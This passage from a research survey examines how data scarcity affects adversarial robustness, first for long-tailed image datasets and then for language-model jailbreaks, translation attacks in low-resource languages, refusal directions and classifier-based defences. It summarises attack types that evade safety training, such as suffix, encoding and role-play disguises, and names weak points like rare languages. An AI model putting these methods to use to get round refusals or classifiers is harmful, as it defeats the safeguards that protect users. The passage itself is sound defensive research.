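The advantage for rare classes is less clear on CIFAR-100-LT. In tests by Cho and colleagues, augmentation with balanced softmax raised robust accuracy by 4.4 points on the ten rarest classes and 4.1 points on the rest. With RoBal, augmentation slightly lowered robust accuracy on the rarest classes. With the balanced teacher, it helped common classes but had almost no effect on the rarest, perhaps because the teacher had already prevented most of the overfitting.

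Generating images of rare classes is also difficult because the generator has few real examples to learn from. *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that diffusion models trained on imbalanced data produce worse images of rare classes, and proposes a training term that makes these images more varied. *DiffuLT* (2024) trains a generator on the long-tailed dataset alone, generates images for each small class until the class reaches a set size, and finds that a classifier trained on the expanded dataset does significantly better on rare classes. This gain is in accuracy on unattacked images, so generated images may not raise robust accuracy on rare classes as much as they have on balanced CIFAR-10, where the generator had 5,000 real images of each class.

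### Few images or imbalance

A long-tailed dataset is smaller than the original, and its classes are unequal in size. To separate the two effects, Wu and colleagues also trained a network on a balanced set with as many images as CIFAR-10-LT, or about 1,400 per class. Its accuracy was lower across all classes than with the full dataset. Training on the long-tailed set made the network more robust on the most common classes than training on either the small balanced set or the full one. The long-tailed and full sets contain the same 5,000 images of airplanes, a common class, so the gain over the full set came from shrinking the other classes. This fits the idea that imbalance biases the network's predictions.

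Cho and colleagues compared standard adversarial training on all of CIFAR-100-LT with the same training on a balanced subset of it. The full dataset gave 7.7% robust accuracy on the ten rarest classes and about 18% on the rest. The subset gave 14.1% on the rarest classes and 15% on the rest. Robust accuracy on the rarest classes nearly doubled without any new images of them, and the difference between rare and common classes almost vanished. Those ten classes may be easier than average, but imbalance clearly caused a large part of their low robust accuracy.

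The scarcity of training images also matters. Cho and colleagues varied the imbalance ratio of CIFAR-100-LT while using their balanced teacher, which removes much of the bias. The last two columns give the share of correctly classified images that the network gets wrong under attack, calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Images in the smallest class | Clean, ten rarest classes | Robust (PGD), ten rarest | Share lost under attack, ten rarest | Share lost under attack, all classes |
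|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44.0% | 20.9% | 53% | 52% |
| 50 | 37.9% | 17.6% | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 33.2% | 13.3% | 60% | 54% |
| 10 | 14.8% | 5.2% | 65% | 56% |

Both accuracies fall steeply as images become scarce. If the argument about rare examples is right, an attack should also overturn a larger share of the correct answers on rare classes. It did not do so for classes with 50 or more images. For classes with 25 or fewer, the share was six to nine points larger, though only three to five points larger with balanced softmax alone.

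Even that difference is uncertain. The ten rarest classes have 1,000 test images in total, and in the last row the network classified only 148 of these correctly before the attack. As with atypical images, some of the difference may also come from difficulty rather than rarity. Ten training images is still many more than the one or two that the argument is mainly about.

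## How far this carries over to language models

A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and adversaries look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer them anyway. The theorems about data and robustness don't apply directly, because they need a perturbation set and researchers have not agreed on one for text. Changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so no limit on a simple distance can serve as ε.

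*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes how the goal of robustness changes for language models. An image classifier has to keep its answer when the input changes slightly, whereas a language model has to avoid harmful output whatever prompt an adversary uses, even if the prompt's meaning changes. In effect, the perturbation set of a dangerous request contains every prompt that could draw out the same answer. Nobody can search that whole set, so published figures give the success rates of particular attacks.

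The amounts of data also differ from those in the image experiments. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied two model families that had learned from about 300 billion and 18 trillion tokens of text before their robustness training, which added attacked examples a few hundred at a time. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues assumes a learner that starts with no knowledge of the classes, which describes these models poorly, so the number of examples they need has to be found by experiment.

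An experiment can measure a shortage of examples by adding more training examples of the same kind and keeping the test the same. When a model fails on a kind of input missing from its training data, a mismatch between training and test inputs may explain the failure equally well, and more examples of the kinds already in the training data might not help.

### Model size, adversarial training and attack effort

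Howe and colleagues avoided the problem of definition by studying classification tasks, such as recognising spam, and adversaries who only add a short string of tokens to the text. Their main attack adds ten tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each text has about 10⁴⁷ altered versions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 108, compared with about 10,000 for a CIFAR-10 image. By the earlier bound for finite perturbation sets, a single robust empirical risk minimiser might need correspondingly less extra data for this attack than for images.

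They fine-tuned models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on 20,000 examples per task. Without adversarial training, larger models were not always more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

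Each round of adversarial training added 200 attacked examples to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds (1,000 attacked examples) cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved. These results reflect a shortage of attacked examples, although each round also added training time.

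Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, but more computation overall, because each round took more. Their advantage came largely from being more robust before the training began. Models that started with a lead kept it but did not extend it.

Attackers also gain from more computation. For every model size that Howe and colleagues tested on spam, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double the computation to keep a 2% success rate. The defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew, so attacks might eventually need more computation than defence, but that is an extrapolation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which also measures attacks by the computation they use, found that the benefit of a larger model depends on the type of attack.

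After training against adversarial text added at the end of the input, larger models kept most of their robustness when the text was inserted 90% of the way through, but no model was reliably robust when it came at the very beginning. The task and the kind of attack were the same, so this failure looks like a mismatch between the positions used in training and testing rather than a shortage of training data.

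### More prompts, or better ones

Hu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an adversarially trained language model may fail on new prompts. Its training may not have found the worst change to each training prompt, or those prompts may cover too little of natural language. They cite Schmidt and colleagues' theorem as one reason to expect the second problem.

To widen coverage, they used a diffusion language model, which can start from a harmful answer and generate prompts likely to produce it. They generated 1,000 candidates for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept the most effective. They then trained Llama 3 8B to refuse these prompts even when an adversary perturbed its internal representation of the tokens. The strongest attack succeeded 54% of the time when they trained with one prompt per behaviour and 22% with 16, an average drop of eight percentage points each time the number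 of prompts doubled.

Only the number of prompts changed in this comparison, so it is good evidence of a shortage. But the choice of prompts mattered even more. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective candidates for each behaviour, the attack still succeeded 61% of the time, more often than when they trained on one effective prompt.

The strongest attack in these tests generates its prompts the same way as the training data, so some of the gain probably comes from a close match between training and test. The training also lowered the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered, from 66% to 46% on one test, about the same as with earlier forms of adversarial training.

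### Requests in rare languages

The closest counterpart to a rare subpopulation in text is a low-resource language, one with little text on the web. According to *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), Yong and colleagues reported in 2023 that attacks based on translation succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured how refusal depends on a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the same harmful requests in 23 languages:

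| Model | Harmful requests refused, languages above 1% of the web text | Harmful requests refused, languages below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |

These are plain translations, and no adversary searched for the worst wording. In the terms used for images, the error on them is closer to clean error on a rare group than to robust error. If the argument about rare examples holds here, an attack should increase error more in rare languages than in common ones, but this experiment does not test that.

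A missing refusal does not always mean a harmful answer. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, found that switching from English did not consistently raise the rate of harmful answers, but mostly produced replies that neither refused nor helped, often because the model had misunderstood. This may explain why Llama 3.1 8B looks much safer in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), which counted unsafe answers instead of missing refusals. The model gave no unsafe answers to the 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to the 375 translated ones (9.3%).

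Rarity can weaken both a model's refusals and its ability to help an attacker, so the overall effect varies between models. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that models tend to give fewer unsafe answers in languages where they are generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.70. English was the safest language for the open models in that study but one of the least safe for Anthropic's Sonnet. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), jailbreaks of the Grok models succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

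Some recent models show hardly any weakness to translated attacks. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives results for languages including Amharic, Basque, Belarusian and Bengali. In these four, the attacks succeeded at most 0.6% of the time against a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, but between 8% and 25% of the time against an Olmo model with 32 billion. A language's rarity on the web cannot by itself explain this difference between the models.

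### Whether safety training reaches those languages

Aziz and colleagues asked whether models fail to recognise harmful requests in rare languages or recognise them and answer anyway. They took the average internal activation for harmful prompts in ten common languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference is a direction v in the model's activation space, and a prompt with activation h gets the harmfulness score ⟨h, v⟩. Removing this direction from the activations nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests in one model and cut the refusal rate below 15% in the other two, so the models' refusals depend on it.

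The same direction also works in rare languages. In most of them, a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts scored lower than in common languages, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses. One or two examples of each kind were often enough to set a better threshold for a language. Learning a new direction from so few examples in that language alone usually worked worse.

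The result resembles the earlier calculation, in which common subpopulations reveal a shared subspace and a rare one then needs very few examples. It suggests that these failures come mostly from a mismatch that a little data can correct, rather than from the lack of a large safety dataset in each language. Scarce text during the original training may still have caused the shift in scores. Aziz and colleagues used 32 examples of each kind per language to set a threshold, then strengthened or removed the direction as each prompt required. This widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

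Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, are much less optimistic. They compared the English direction r, again a difference of averages, with the corresponding direction r′ in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and calculated how much of the English signal remains:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\langle r, r'\rangle}{\langle r, r\rangle}.$$

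For literal translations, r′ was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the prompts to suit the local culture made little difference to r′, so the wording is probably not the main problem.

A small positive share is compatible with the findings of Aziz and colleagues, because a weak signal can still separate two groups if the scores within each group vary little. A negative share conflicts with their findings because it means that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones. The two studies therefore seem to disagree in some cases, such as Swahili in Qwen2.5. The teams used different prompts and layers, and Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages while Oppong and colleagues used only English. Both teams still conclude that the models have learned what harm is in common languages and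 fail to apply that knowledge in rare ones.

### One example of each attack

The best evidence that defenders don't need many examples comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They accept that new jailbreaks will get through and ask how quickly a defender can block similar ones. For each of six types of attack, they gave the defender one successful example, and a language model wrote 1,000 variants that kept its style but asked for different harmful things. They then fine-tuned a classifier on these variants and on harmless prompts, to screen prompts before the main model answers.

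Averaged over three main models, this reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same six types by 99.6% (a factor of more than 240). It reduced the success rate of unseen variants of those types, such as the same attack with an additional layer of encoding, by 93.6% (a factor of more than 15). The classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. Peng and colleagues did not test entirely new types of attack, so the result shows protection only against the same types and their close variants.

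The average success rate over both tests fell from 12% without the generated variants to about 1.3% with 1,000 per type. Peng and colleagues kept the training sets equally large by repeating existing examples when they had fewer variants, so the improvement came from variety rather than longer training. This makes the result one of the clearest measurements of a data shortage in text.

One observed example was enough only because other models supplied the missing data. The generator had learned from a huge amount of text, and the classifier was already a safety classifier. As with generated images, the method uses more existing knowledge than ordinary training does, so it doesn't contradict the lower bounds. The attacks also weren't adapted to the new classifier, and Peng and colleagues warn that adversaries who know how the defence works may design attacks around it.

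Some types of attack are harder to learn than others. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that its classifier adapted to new attack types in 2 to 38 update steps, with a median of 2. The more complex types took longer, and protection against them often levelled off lower.

### Classifiers trained on generated prompts

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, generated training data without waiting for an attack. They wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, and a language model produced prompts and answers for each rule. Other programs then translated, paraphrased and disguised these texts. In a test on questions about chemical weapons, the resulting classifiers blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the main model alone blocked 14%. The attempts used techniques and transformations that had not been used to augment the training data, so protection extended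 beyond the forms seen in training. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

More training data, larger classifiers and a greater variety of transformations all improved robustness. The gain from more data measures a shortage of examples, and the gain from more varied transformations shows the value of covering more forms. Real attacks were less useful as training data. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned models on successful attacks, but the protection did not carry over reliably from ordinary text to computer code, which again suggests a mismatch.

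People paid to break the system are a harder test because they adapt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on a system with separate classifiers for prompts and answers. They then gave the prompt classifier the answer as well, without training it specially for this. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, where the earlier rate would predict about four. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that some weaknesses came from the classifier's limited input rather than from too few training examples.

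The final system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no single attack got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. This is strong evidence of practical robustness, though human testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

### When test prompts come from another source

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much a mismatch between training and test data can matter, even when data is plentiful. Fomin trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, a malicious prompt outscored a harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested on it, this fell to 91.2%, making wrong orderings 22 times as common.

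The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Many of these contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so features such as email formatting can reveal the label. Giving some examples more weight and balancing the classes did not close the gap. More prompts from the familiar datasets would hardly help, since accuracy on them was already almost perfect. The loss can be smaller. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), a web-agent classifier's accuracy fell only from about 93% to 90.8% on kinds of website left out of its training.

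*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the security company Sangfor updated while customers were using it. For each new threat, staff collected at least 30 examples and language models generated about 4,000 more, half of them harmless. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 100 when it misses no threats and raises no false alarms.

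| New threat, in order of arrival | Before any update | After updates for earlier threats only | After its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial misinformation | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Requests disguised as role play | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58 | 69 | 97 |

Updating the classifier for other threats raised its score on a given threat by 3 to 11 points, and updating it for that threat raised the score by another 11 to 74. Protection therefore spread only a little to new types of threat. Before each update, the classifier had trained on few or no examples of that threat, so its low scores could reflect either a shortage of examples or a mismatch between the training data and the threat.

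Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further human help. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language, which it failed to block after two attempts. Ming and colleagues attribute this failure to the models that generate the training data, which are weak in such languages. This is only one case, but it shows a limit of learning from few examples, because generated variants can replace missing data only where the generator has learned from enough text.
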